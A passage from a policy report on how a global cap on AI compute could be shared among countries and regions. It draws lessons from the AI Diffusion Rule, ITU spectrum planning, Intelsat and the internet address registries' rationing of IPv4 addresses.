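No such plan covers the large constellations of low-orbit satellites that now provide internet access. *First Come, Only Served*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, proposes guaranteeing each country a share of the frequencies now and letting it sell what it cannot use. SpaceX operates more than 8,000 Starlink satellites and plans 42,000. China plans about 28,000 but is far behind. So poor countries are no longer the only latecomers with a complaint, and a country as powerful as China could ignore the ITU's rules if it thought them unfair.

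### The American attempt at country quotas

Only one government has tried to set quotas for AI chips country by country. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated exports of advanced American chips worldwide. The rule could apply so widely because American companies designed nearly all powerful AI chips.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy without limit. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy practically nothing. Each of the other countries, well over 100 of them, could buy up to about 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027.

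This limit did not depend on population, so India would have had one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 people and Iceland one for every eight. There was also no world total to divide, because the top tier had no ceiling. The quotas existed to preserve a lead for the United States and its partners, so they are not a precedent for dividing a global cap.

The exemptions could also be much larger than the quotas. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count toward a country's limit. A government could double the limit to about 100,000 by signing a security agreement with the United States. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for a special status to buy up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's basic quota.

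For the largest buyers, approval as a company mattered more than the country limit. Large cloud companies from top-tier countries could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their AI compute in those countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 70,000 in Brazil without using any of Brazil's quota.

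Nvidia objected that the rule would hurt American sales without improving security. European officials complained that it split their single market by putting ten EU members in the top tier and leaving out the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. That warning now looks overstated, at least for the near term. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

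On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-rate. Because the quotas never took effect, they provide no evidence of whether such limits would have held. Their withdrawal does suggest that a government will struggle to keep a scheme that its own exporters and many of its allies oppose.

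No new set of country quotas replaced the rule. Washington went back to granting licences and negotiated large sales with particular governments, notably the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), it restored the earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extended them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be sent on to China. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so two buyers in the same country can face different rules depending on where their parent company is based.

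The November rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said it wanted to stop companies using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). The researcher Lennart Heim had described this gap in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, pointing out that an AI chip, unlike a missile, is useful to someone who doesn't physically have it. A compute quota would raise the same problem, since governments would have to decide whether chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company counted toward China's share or Malaysia's.

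### Where the chips are

Any formula based on existing holdings needs a figure for each country, and the figures depend on what one counts. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%. Its newer estimate, which uses customs records and covers chips outside large clusters, is that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

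The shares are different when measured by power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026, data centres of all kinds will have 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, and about 2 in Latin America. That would give the United States about half of the total and China more than a fifth. Earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

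A census of cloud services produced yet another ranking. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, lists the places where six large cloud companies offered GPUs in October 2023. China had 27 of the 101 places and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine that offered the H100, then the most powerful chip, were in the United States. The census left out Google's own AI chips and the number of chips at each place, so it is better evidence of how many countries had no cloud GPUs than of how much compute each country had. It found cloud GPUs in only 30 countries, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

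The largest sites are also very unequal. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many. Epoch AI's profile of the Huawei campus, *Huawei Horinger*, projects that it will have 141,000 by early 2028.

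Europe is also far behind. In *The Compute Coalition*, which urges democracies to build more data centres, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) say that Europe's large publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips.

Compute is also not always owned or used in the country where it is located. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. Counting by location would reward a country for hosting foreign companies, while counting by ownership would add American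 data centres in Ireland to the American total.

### Three ways to divide ten million chips

The table divides the hypothetical cap of 10 million H100-equivalents in three ways: by each country's share of existing AI compute, by population, and equally among the five internet registry regions. The third way assumes that each region then divides its 2 million among its countries by population.

| | Existing holdings | Population | Equal regions |
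|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.2 million | 0.42 million | 1.8 million |
| China | 1.0 million | 1.7 million | 0.65 million |
| All other countries | 1.8 million | 7.9 million | 7.6 million |

The United States would accept division by existing holdings and almost certainly reject every other rule in the table. Compared with division by holdings, division by population would cut its quota by 94%, to less than half of Colossus 2, and division by regions would cut it by three quarters. American companies would oppose both, and so would any administration that regards a lead over China as a matter of security.

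China would have trouble with all three formulas. The first would make its present disadvantage permanent, since China's whole quota would be smaller than Colossus 2. It would also turn smuggling into a diplomatic problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, although the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. To get credit for those chips, China would have to declare them, and the United States would have to reward a breach of its own export controls.

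Dividing the limit by population would give China four times the American quota, but India would get slightly more than China. Dividing it equally among regions would be worst for China, which would have to share 2 million with India, Japan, Indonesia and the rest of Asia and the Pacific. China would more likely demand the same quota as the United States, whatever the formula, as rival powers often do in arms control.

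India and most of Africa would naturally argue for division by population, which would give India about 1.8 million and Africa 1.9 million. Both now hold very little. Latin America would prefer equal shares for each region, which would give it 2 million instead of the 0.8 million it would get by population. Europe would gain from either change, but under the registry map it would share its region with Russia, the Gulf states and much of Central Asia, and European governments are unlikely to want to negotiate their quota with Moscow. The outcome of an equal division among regions therefore depends on who draws the regions, which mattered much less when each region was getting one block of addresses.

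Countries would also need money to fill their quotas. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger campus cost about $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, Africa would need about $150 billion to use its whole share, around a twentieth of the continent's annual output. Cheap electricity would not help much. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, modelled trade in AI compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differed by only 12 to 20 percent, because hardware is the main expense and costs about the same everywhere. Small disadvantages in regulation, finance or buyers' trust can cancel the benefit of cheap power. Unless they could sell their quotas or attract foreign companies, many countries would leave the quotas unused, as most did with their satellite positions.

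The date for measuring holdings would also matter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a count from two years ago would be badly out of date. Choosing a future date would encourage everyone to buy chips before then. China would probably want an early date, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

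Both precedents suggest a mixture in which early holders keep most of what they have and latecomers get a reserved part. In the example, governments might divide 8 million in proportion to existing holdings and reserve 2 million, or 400,000 for each region. The United States would get about 6.1 million instead of 7.2 million, and China about 0.93 million. Africa's reserve would be as large as five Horingers. Incumbents would lose less than under the other formulas, but they would still hold most of the compute, and India would have good reason to object.

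The cap would be easier to divide if it were well above present holdings, because governments could then share out future growth without taking chips from anyone. The ITU could similarly make room for latecomers in frequencies nobody was using yet. A cap low enough to slow AI development would leave no such room.

### Sharing machines instead of quotas

Countries could also own data centres jointly and divide their use. The closest historical example is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications system. Members put in capital and paid for the service, and in return received a share of the profits, access to the technical information, and a chance to win contracts. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model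 for a joint project to build human-level AI.

Each member's share depended on its use of the system. Before there was any use to measure, the founders estimated it from international telephone traffic. They also counted American domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. The most important decisions also needed another 12.5%, which the Americans could get only with some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Canada, Japan and Australia together could break a European veto.

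The Europeans accepted this because they lacked the technology to build a rival system, which they had considered threatening to do. The United States could have gone ahead alone, but it wanted developing countries to join its system rather than a Soviet one. It also promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system. The new agreements also allowed regional systems, which the earlier ones had ruled out, and by the 1980s Intelsat was competing with Eutelsat in Europe and Arabsat in the Middle East.

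A compute pool on these lines might take a million of the 10 million H100-equivalents and sell time on them to members. A Kenyan university could then use 1,000 chips for a month without its government building a data centre or defending a national quota for decades. But if votes were proportional to use, Kenya would have little say, and the first estimate of use would again favour the United States.

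Ownership might not guarantee access either. Intelsat's members owned the ground stations on their own territory, whereas members of a compute pool would depend on the country hosting the machines. The United States already uses export licences to decide who may rent American chips in other countries, and it could similarly control access to a pool on its own soil. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies for AI hardware far more than it did for satellites, which would help the other members. The Netherlands and Taiwan, without which nobody can make the most advanced chips, could demand a larger share than their use would justify.

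Intelsat also worked well without its founders' main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched its own small system, Intersputnik, in 1971. A compute pool for the United States and its friends could likewise work without China, but an aggregate cap would have to include it.

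## Deciding what regional bodies should control

Running a compute cap would involve setting the total, dividing it, judging applicants, recording holdings, inspecting, punishing violations and changing the rules. Regional bodies do much of this work for internet addresses and almost none of it for radio.

| Power | Internet addresses | Radio spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the total | Nobody, since the format fixes it | Nobody, since physics limits it |
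| Dividing it | IANA, among the five registries | World conferences, by service and sometimes by country; otherwise the order of filing |
| Judging applicants | Regional registry, or a national one in some countries | National governments; the ITU's Bureau checks their filings |
| Recording holdings | Regional registry | The ITU's Bureau, in the Master Register |
| Inspecting | Regional registry, mostly from documents | National governments, which monitor the airwaves |
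| Punishing | Regional registry, by cancelling a registration | National governments, by fines, loss of licence or prison |
| Changing the rules | Each region's network community; all five and ICANN for rules that bind IANA | Member states at a world conference |

Neither the internet address regime nor the radio spectrum regime has ever had to set a total, so neither shows whether regional bodies could set one for compute. They would be badly placed to do so, because if each of the five regions set its own limit, the world total would be the sum of those limits, and every region would gain by raising its own.

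### How a registry makes its rules

The regional registries make policy by consensus, in a process open to anyone. At APNIC, a network engineer who wants to change a rule posts a proposal to a public mailing list some weeks before one of the registry's two yearly meetings. People debate it on the list and at the meeting. The chair of the policy group then judges, without counting votes, whether the remaining objections are serious enough to stop it. If the proposal passes, members get another month to comment before APNIC's elected council endorses it. Government officials may take part, but they have no more say than the engineers.

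Open policymaking works well for rules that the participants must apply to their own networks, but it gives power to whoever turns up. In a comment on CircleID's *How Regional Internet Registries Should Adapt to Current Markets*, Mike Burns, an address broker with a commercial interest in looser rules, guessed that fewer than a hundred people worldwide dominate registry policy. Far more money would be at stake in a compute body than in a registry, and employees of a few AI companies could easily dominate it. Governments that see compute as a matter of national security would be very unlikely to leave the decision to a mailing list.

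### Agreeing on one rule for five regions

A few global policies bind all five regional registries. These policies cover only how IANA hands out numbers to the registries, and each region then decides who qualifies for them. ICANN's *Global Addressing Policies* lists three, covering IPv6 addresses (2006), the numbers that identify whole networks (2010) and leftover IPv4 addresses.

The Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which links the registries to ICANN, sets out the procedure for making global policy in its *Global PDP*. Anyone may propose a policy. Each region discusses it at an open meeting, and the registries' staff work out what the regional versions have in common. Every region must then ratify the common text. A council with three members from each region has 60 days to check that the registries considered all the main viewpoints. ICANN's board then has 60 days to accept the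 policy, ask for changes, or reject it by a two-thirds vote. If the board does nothing, the policy takes effect.

The policy on leftover IPv4 addresses took three attempts. In early 2009, all five regions began discussing how to distribute blocks that holders might give back after IANA's pool ran out. According to AFRINIC's *Global Policy for Post Exhaustion IPv4 Allocation Mechanisms by the IANA* (2011), four regions agreed, but the ARIN community substantially rewrote the text. The original required each registry to pass recovered addresses on to IANA, while ARIN's version let each registry choose whether to do so. ARIN's region held most of the legacy addresses, so it had the most to give back. ICANN (2011) reported that the registries' executive council abandoned the proposal because the versions differed.

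A second attempt met disagreement over which registries should be eligible and when a registry counted as exhausted, because no definition suited all five. AFRINIC explained that the third proposal avoided this disagreement by giving every registry an equal share. The proposal reached ARIN's mailing list in March 2011. ICANN received no public comments on it and ratified it on 6 May 2012, more than three years after the first discussions (ICANN, 2012).

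Requiring all regions to agree therefore let the one with the largest holdings block a rule that might have disadvantaged it. A compute regime with the same procedure would give North America a veto over any redistribution, but the United States would probably not join without one.

### Recognising registries, and national registries inside them

In 2001 there were three registries. ARIN served North America, Latin America and part of Africa, and RIPE NCC served the rest of Africa. ICANN's *ICP-2* (2001) set ten conditions for a new registry. Among other things, the registry had to cover a region of roughly continental size, be the only one there, treat all applicants equally, and show that a very substantial majority of the region's internet providers supported it. LACNIC met the conditions in 2002 and AFRINIC in 2005.

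ICP-2 has no procedure for removing a registry that fails, and the breakdown of the African registry made the gap urgent. The registries asked for a revision in October 2023. *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025), published by the registries' joint body, the Number Resource Organization (NRO), would have required unanimous support from the existing registries before ICANN could recognise or remove one. The next draft, ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries*, lowers the threshold to two thirds. Four of the five registries would have to support a new one, and ICANN could disregard an objection from a registry that stood to lose territory or revenue. Three of the other four would have to support a removal. Each registry would be audited at least every five years, and an emergency operator could take over a failing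 registry's services for 90 days at a time. In September 2026 the NRO still called the text a recommended draft.

Two of the draft's conditions would be hard for a regional compute body to meet. A registry's region must contain many distinct jurisdictions, and no government or private party may have undue influence over its services. A North American compute body would work almost entirely in one country and depend on a few companies for its fees.

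Some regions also have national registries. The NRO's *RIR Comparative Policy Overview* (2026) lists seven in APNIC's region (South Korea, China, Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, India and Vietnam) and two in Latin America (Brazil and Mexico). They give out addresses under the regional rules, and an applicant in Japan or India can apply to APNIC instead. For compute, a national office could handle applications in the local language while a regional body wrote the rules. China would surely insist on its own office but would be much less likely to let a Chinese company apply elsewhere.

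Taiwan's place on the list matters because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a member of the ITU or the United Nations, so a compute agreement among UN members would leave it out. The registries can include it because they deal with organisations rather than states.

### Radio: national licences and regional plans

The ITU's three regions are divisions of the frequency table and have no authority of their own. ITU's *Spectrum management* (2020) treats the use of frequencies as a matter of state sovereignty. Governments license users, monitor the airwaves and stop interference, and their obligations under the ITU treaty are only to one another. According to Rancy's *The global framework for managing the radio-frequency spectrum* (2020), the ITU splits the remaining work among world conferences, which write the rules, an elected board of twelve, which interprets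 them, and the Radiocommunication Bureau, which administers them and which Rancy then directed.

Regional groups, such as CEPT in Europe, CITEL in the Americas and the African Telecommunications Union, sit between governments and the ITU. They cannot issue licenses. Governments use them to agree on joint proposals before a conference, so that a small country does not have to argue alone against the United States or China. Small countries also struggle to attend every ITU meeting. Rancy counts about 30 study meetings a year, each with delegates from around 50 of the ITU's more than 190 members.

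A country can still depart from a joint position at home. In 2015 eight countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, wanted the next conference to consider the 28 gigahertz band for 5G mobile networks. They could not persuade the other members, so they recorded their concerns and kept preparing to use the band. The treaty allowed them to use it as long as they did not interfere with their neighbours.

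Television is the most successful example of governments sharing out frequencies by region. In 2006, delegations from more than 100 countries in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia spent five weeks in Geneva planning the move to digital broadcasting. Each country submitted the stations it wanted. Computers at the ITU and at CERN, the nearby physics laboratory, calculated which stations would interfere with one another, and neighbouring countries negotiated over the conflicts before the next round of calculations. The final plan had about 70,000 digital entries. Most countries, large or small, received enough frequencies for seven or eight nationwide sets of channels in the main television band. Under the agreement, most analogue stations would lose protection from interference after 17 June 2015.

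Some countries in Africa missed the deadline, and Italian stations went on interfering with broadcasts in neighbouring countries for years. But the plan has lasted, and governments still amend it by agreement with the neighbours they affect. The plan was possible because digital broadcasting left room for more channels, so nearly everyone gained, and because television signals fade with distance, so the channels Finland received did not affect Portugal. A compute cap, by contrast, would take something away from the largest holders, and a dangerous model trained in one region could do harm in all of them.

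The Geneva plan did not need a regional authority either. Governments negotiated it, the ITU did the calculations, and each government still licenses its own broadcasters.

### What different regional rules cost

The internet registries do have authority over applicants, and they have used it to write rules that differ by region. The table shows the differences that matter most to an applicant who could choose a region, according to the NRO.

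| Registry | What an applicant needs in the region | Using addresses outside the region | IPv4 transfers to other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC | Legal presence and infrastructure | Only to support connections back to Africa, for addresses from its last stocks | No |
| APNIC | Legal presence or a network | Allowed for holders located in the region | Yes, if the other registry's policy is suitable |
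| ARIN | Legal presence and infrastructure | Allowed for holders with a real connection to the region who use at least 1,024 addresses there | Yes, if the other registry also tests need |
| LACNIC | Legal presence and infrastructure | Networks must mainly serve the region | Yes |
| RIPE NCC | One active network element | No separate rule | Yes, if policies are compatible |

A hosting company with customers on every continent could put a router in Amsterdam and join RIPE NCC, which sets no conditions for membership. It would gain little today, because a new member can get only 256 addresses, after a wait. Choosing a registry mattered much more when one still had plenty of addresses and the others had run out. Outsiders' use of African addresses became part of the dispute that crippled AFRINIC.

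The differences also slow down legitimate users. In the CircleID article, Vincentas Grinius complains that differing documents and approval procedures can delay address transfers by months or years. Grinius co-founded a company that leases addresses, so he would benefit from simpler rules, but the table makes his complaint plausible. RIPE NCC has dropped the needs test for transfers within its region, but when the seller's registry tests need, RIPE NCC still asks the buyer for a plan to use at least half of the addresses within five years.

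Regional rules have some advantages. LACNIC, for instance, did not need other regions' agreement to require that providers applying for IPv4 addresses also take IPv6 addresses.

The freedom to choose a region would be much more valuable for compute, because a developer can use chips anywhere over a network. Suppose a Californian developer has used up its American quota. It keeps its engineers in San Francisco but sets up a subsidiary in Nairobi, applies for part of the 400,000 H100-equivalents that the mixed formula reserved for Africa, and rents chips in Norway. The African body then has a record of a Kenyan company, the European body has a record of a Norwegian data centre, and the North American body has no record of the run.

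A rule like ARIN's would not prevent this. Under such a rule, a company might only have to run 1,000 chips in Africa before using the rest of its quota to train a model on 100,000 chips in Norway. To prevent it, the five bodies would need one definition of the user, probably based on the ultimate parent company, and one shared record of chips and tenants. A single body could then write the eligibility rules just as well, and the regions would lose the power that internet registries use most.

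### Regions, chip suppliers or two governments

Regional bodies would still be useful where countries hold too little compute to use it alone. If the reserve of 400,000 H100-equivalents were divided equally among Africa's 54 countries, each would get about 7,400, far fewer than a developer needs for a frontier run. A regional body could keep the reserve together and award it to a few projects. It could also keep records for universities and small companies that a global inspector would have no time for.

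But a few suppliers provide most of the world's compute, and they could enforce a cap before chips reach any region. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose eleven controls on compute, including production quotas, a global chip registry, checks on buyers, and licences that chips need to keep working. They compare preventive controls to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying workers. Under the example cap, the few companies that make or design AI chips would ship them only to buyers with a quota. Inspectors could then compare a few firms' sales with the register, instead of starting with thousands of data centres.

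Radio regulators also control sales. The ITU expects governments to keep equipment off the market unless it meets technical standards. Rancy reports that half of the Wi-Fi devices in one band shared with weather radar do not comply, and that the interference affects forecasts. AI chips cost far more than Wi-Fi devices and come from far fewer firms, so controls on their sale should work better.

Suppliers could do nothing, though, about the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents already sold, and they often do not know who rents the chips they sell. Because they make money from every sale, they would also need supervision by the governments of the countries where they operate, chiefly the United States, with the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea holding some influence. Other countries' quotas would then depend on American decisions, much as they would have under the AI Diffusion Rule. China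 could not rely on such a system and would keep building its own chips.

The United States and China could instead begin with a bilateral agreement. About 82% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the two countries, so they could set a total, fix their own quotas and inspect each other without waiting for nearly 200 governments. Each could also retaliate if the other cheated, which no regional registry could do. The Geneva plan and the dispute over leftover addresses both suggest that the parties with the most to lose have to agree in any case.

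But in the example the remaining 18% is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 18 clusters of 100,000 chips. American and Chinese developers could rent those clusters unless the agreement also covered them. Other governments would have good reason to refuse limits they had no part in setting. A two-country agreement would also end as soon as either country left.

The most workable arrangement probably combines all three. The United States and China would have to agree on the total and their own quotas, with the chip-producing countries involved early. Suppliers would check quotas before shipping, and an inspectorate acceptable to both countries would monitor the largest clusters. Regional bodies would manage the reserves and the smaller holders under common rules. They would have far less power than an internet registry, but more than a regional group at the ITU.

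### The pace of rule changes

Each world radio conference sets the agenda for the next, about four years later. If a problem came up now, governments could use the 2027 conference to put it on the next agenda, and decide it around 2031. Rancy writes that worldwide agreement on a band usually takes several conferences. The 2007 conference opened frequencies around 700 megahertz to mobile phones in the Americas and Asia, and the 2015 conference extended this to the whole world. Governments agreed on frequencies for third-generation mobile networks in 1992, and commercial use began in 2002.

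The delays protect people who have spent money under the old rules. Broadcasters need years to leave a band. Rancy estimates that investments totalling more than €10 trillion depend on the radio system. Data centre owners would want the same protection, and those with the most chips would gain most from it.

Registries can move faster within one region, where a proposal may pass in less than a year. Changes to the whole system take much longer. The revision of ICP-2 took from October 2023 to July 2026 to produce a recommended draft. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026) followed two earlier versions, public consultations and several workshops.

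If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, the same chips could do about 80 times as much after four years. At the present growth rate, the computing power sold each quarter would also rise about 40-fold over that period. A cap that governments could revise only at a conference held every four years would be out of date for most of the time it was in force. Even in the 14 months that the last IPv4 policy took, the amount a chip could do would more than triple.

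Both regimes have ways to act between full negotiations. The ITU's board of twelve adjusts how the Bureau applies the treaty. If ICANN's board does not act on a policy within 60 days, the policy counts as approved, so a busy or divided board cannot stall what the regions have agreed. A compute agreement could go further by cutting the cap every quarter, using a formula tied to measured progress in algorithms, unless a large majority of members voted to stop the cut. Members would still argue over the measurements, and the largest holders of compute would have to accept the schedule of cuts in advance. ITU members have never given their board the power to change the frequency table, and governments would probably be at least as reluctant to give up control of a compute cap.

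## Judging applications for a share

A regional body in charge of a compute reserve would probably have more applicants than it could satisfy, so it would have to choose among them. For about twenty years, the internet registries allocated addresses by need. As their stocks ran low, they switched to flat rations and then to waiting lists.

### How the needs test worked

An applicant forecast how many addresses it would use and sent the registry evidence. *No Need* (Anderson, 2013), a talk to European network operators, showed a sample form for an invented bank with 11 branches. The bank's provider had divided the network into six parts, such as workstations and branch offices, and estimated how many addresses each would need immediately, later on, and by the end of the period. The totals were 266, 353 and 486, so the provider asked for a block of 512. The form also listed the bank's switches,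 servers and firewalls by make and model, and came with a network diagram.

Registries started new providers on a small block, regardless of their plans, and gave them more once they had used most of it, which in most regions meant 80%. A provider with 1,024 addresses had to put about 820 into use before it could apply again, so one that inflated its first forecast waited longer for its second grant. Some of these thresholds remain in force. ARIN requires 80% use of everything an applicant holds and at least 50% of each block, while AFRINIC requires 90%, according to the NRO.

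Forecasts usually covered 12 months. ARIN and RIPE NCC cut the period to three months as the shortage approached, so that nobody could take a year's supply just before the end. Huston (2012), in *Addressing 2011*, noted that in theory the change should not affect total consumption, since a growing company would apply four times a year. ARIN's largest grants did shrink, but the American economy was also weak, and he could not separate the two causes.

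The test matched grants to the size of the applicant, so a few large companies took a large share of the addresses. The five registries made 6,100 grants in the first ten months of 2010, and Huston (2010) calculated in *When?* that 55 of them accounted for 47% of the addresses.

### The rush before April 2011

In the same article Huston forecast when each registry would reach its last /8. He extended past demand forward, added random variation, and ran the model a million times. His forecast for Europe, September 2012, was correct. For Asia and the Pacific he forecast November 2011, with a standard deviation of about five weeks, but APNIC reached its last /8 on 15 April 2011, seven months earlier than forecast.

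APNIC gave out about 2.3 million addresses a week in 2010 and 6.9 million a week in the first 16 weeks of 2011, including 41 million in March alone. Huston called this a panic. Richter and colleagues thought it might only reflect the growth of the internet in Asia, but ordinary growth rarely triples demand within a few months.

Operators rushed to apply for addresses despite the needs test. An operator that would need addresses next year could often justify asking for them this year, and it had good reason to do so if its rivals were applying.

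CircleID (2012) reported that Europe had no such rush in 2011. RIPE NCC's grants fell by 23% that year, which Huston linked to the debt crisis. A government that announced a start date for a compute cap would give developers a similar deadline, although chip factories could not triple their output in three months.

### One small block each

Once APNIC reached its last /8, it limited every new and existing account holder to one /22, or 1,024 addresses (APNIC, 2011). A /8 yields 16,384 blocks of that size. The region's operators had agreed on the rule in 2008, so nobody had to negotiate it during the rush. BTW Media, an internet industry news site, reports that 180 requests were waiting when the limit took effect.

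Monthly consumption fell from 41 million addresses in March to between 60,000 and 130,000 for the rest of the year. At the 2010 rate the last /8 would have run out in about seven weeks, but it lasted more than 12 years, partly because APNIC halved the limit to 512 addresses in 2019. By October 2023 only 121 blocks of 256 addresses were left.

RIPE NCC introduced the same limit of one /22 in September 2012. At the 2011 rate of allocation, its last /8 would have lasted less than five months, but its free pool lasted until November 2019, partly because about 9 million addresses came back from IANA and former holders. CircleID (2013) reported that RIPE NCC had given out the first 1,000 blocks in five months, with no rush of requests, and that new organisations were still joining. The registry had about 8,800 members then and 19,800 by October 2019.

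The limit worked so well because it ended the very large grants that had used up most of the supply. It also meant that the size of a grant hardly depended on need. A new village provider got 1,024 addresses, which was enough to start, while a mobile operator with millions of customers got the same number and had to buy more or make its customers share addresses.

### Extra accounts

The limit applied to each member account, known as a local internet registry (LIR), and one company could open several. RIPE NCC's staff had warned about this before the rule passed. Cobley's *RIPE NCC Members and Multiple LIR Accounts* reports that 123 members, about 1% of the total, had used extra accounts to collect 609 of the 8,609 blocks (7%) given out by January 2016.

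In July 2015 the registry began to make recipients hold their blocks for 24 months before transferring them, and that November its board stopped members from opening extra accounts. Some people then set up new companies just to collect addresses. In May 2016 the members voted to allow extra accounts again, reasoning that the registry would at least know who was behind them. By October 2019, 1,375 members had 5,200 extra accounts (Wilhelm 2019, *25,000 LIRs*). One member had 69, enough to collect about 70,000 addresses under a rule meant to give each member 1,024.

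The extra accounts used up the pool faster. At the end of 2015, RIPE NCC was giving out 8.5 blocks a day and expected the pool to last until January 2021 (Wijte, 2015), but it ran out 14 months earlier. At 8.5 blocks a day, the blocks that went to the 5,200 extra accounts would have supplied newcomers for another 20 months. The rush that Europe had avoided in 2011 also came as the pool ran low, with a record 788 new accounts in July 2019.

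APNIC had the same problem on a smaller scale. By early 2013 its staff had seen companies create new members, collect a block for each, and transfer the blocks to an existing member. Only 32 of the first 2,110 blocks had been transferred by then, some of them probably for innocent reasons. Since 2017 APNIC has made recipients keep such blocks for five years.

### Today's waiting lists

In Europe, a member that has never received IPv4 addresses from RIPE NCC can now queue for a single block of 256 addresses (a /24). In July 2026, 753 accounts were waiting, and the first in line had waited 454 days (RIPE NCC, 2026).

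ARIN serves its queue about once a quarter from whatever blocks have come back to it, so the supply is erratic. ARIN's *IPv4 Waiting List Distribution* (2026) records 67 requests filled in April, and ARIN's July notice (2026) records 307. IPv4.Global's *ARIN Distributes IPv4 Addresses to Over 500 Organizations* (2025) reports that ARIN served 587 organisations in October 2025 and left 421 waiting, one of them since June 2023. IPv4.Global, a broker that benefits when organisations buy addresses instead of waiting, put the open-market price of a /24 at about $7,500.

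LACNIC, whose pool ran out in August 2020, also has a waiting list. APNIC and AFRINIC have kept a small number of addresses for newcomers. APNIC gives a new account holder up to 512 addresses, and AFRINIC's rules allow up to 1,024 for an applicant that can show eight months of need.

### Europe drops the needs test

In 2013 Tore Anderson, an engineer at the IT company Redpill Linpro, proposed that RIPE NCC stop requiring applicants to prove need and providers to keep forms for each customer (proposal 2013-03). He argued that the paperwork had been meant to make the free pool last, and the pool was gone. In the eight months after the last /8 came into use, European providers had recorded about 250,000 assignments to customers. A provider that wasted its addresses would now hurt only itself, because it could not come back for more.

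Tore Anderson also thought the test was easy to cheat. He joked that if providers no longer had to justify what they gave their customers, a provider could assign a trillion billion addresses to its coffee machine and claim to need them all. Even under the existing rules, he wrote on the policy mailing list, a member qualified for its last block if it planned to give one address to one customer within a year.

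In CircleID's *Removing Need at RIPE* (2013), Chris Grundemann replied that responsible network managers track address use anyway, so copying the figures into a form was no great burden. Malcolm Hutty of the London Internet Exchange pointed out in *2013-03 New Draft Document and Impact Analysis Published* (2013) that the need requirement had two aims, making the supply last and distributing it fairly, and that the empty pool had ended only the first. Without a principle of need, he argued, the registry would have no grounds to refuse someone who registered 5,000 companies to collect 5,000 blocks, though he thought this unlikely to happen. He also worried about politics, because the registries had long told governments that they allocated addresses on technical grounds, according to need, and some governments wanted the ITU to take over.

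RIPE NCC's board was also uneasy. In an analysis that Madaio (2013) circulated under the same title, it warned that registries with needs tests might not allow transfers to Europe and that members could face challenges under EU competition law. Gert Doering, who chaired the policy group, thought the practical effect would be small because the registry had always expected every member to claim its one block.

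The proposal went ahead after the words "No Need" were removed from its title (Schmidt, 2013, in *2013-03*), and the community accepted it in February 2014 (Schmidt, 2014, in *2013-03 Proposal Accepted*).

Some people set up companies to collect address blocks, but the needs test would probably not have stopped them. APNIC kept its test and had the same problem, and it is easy to invent a company that plans to serve one customer. Governments did not take over the registries.

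### What the ITU checks

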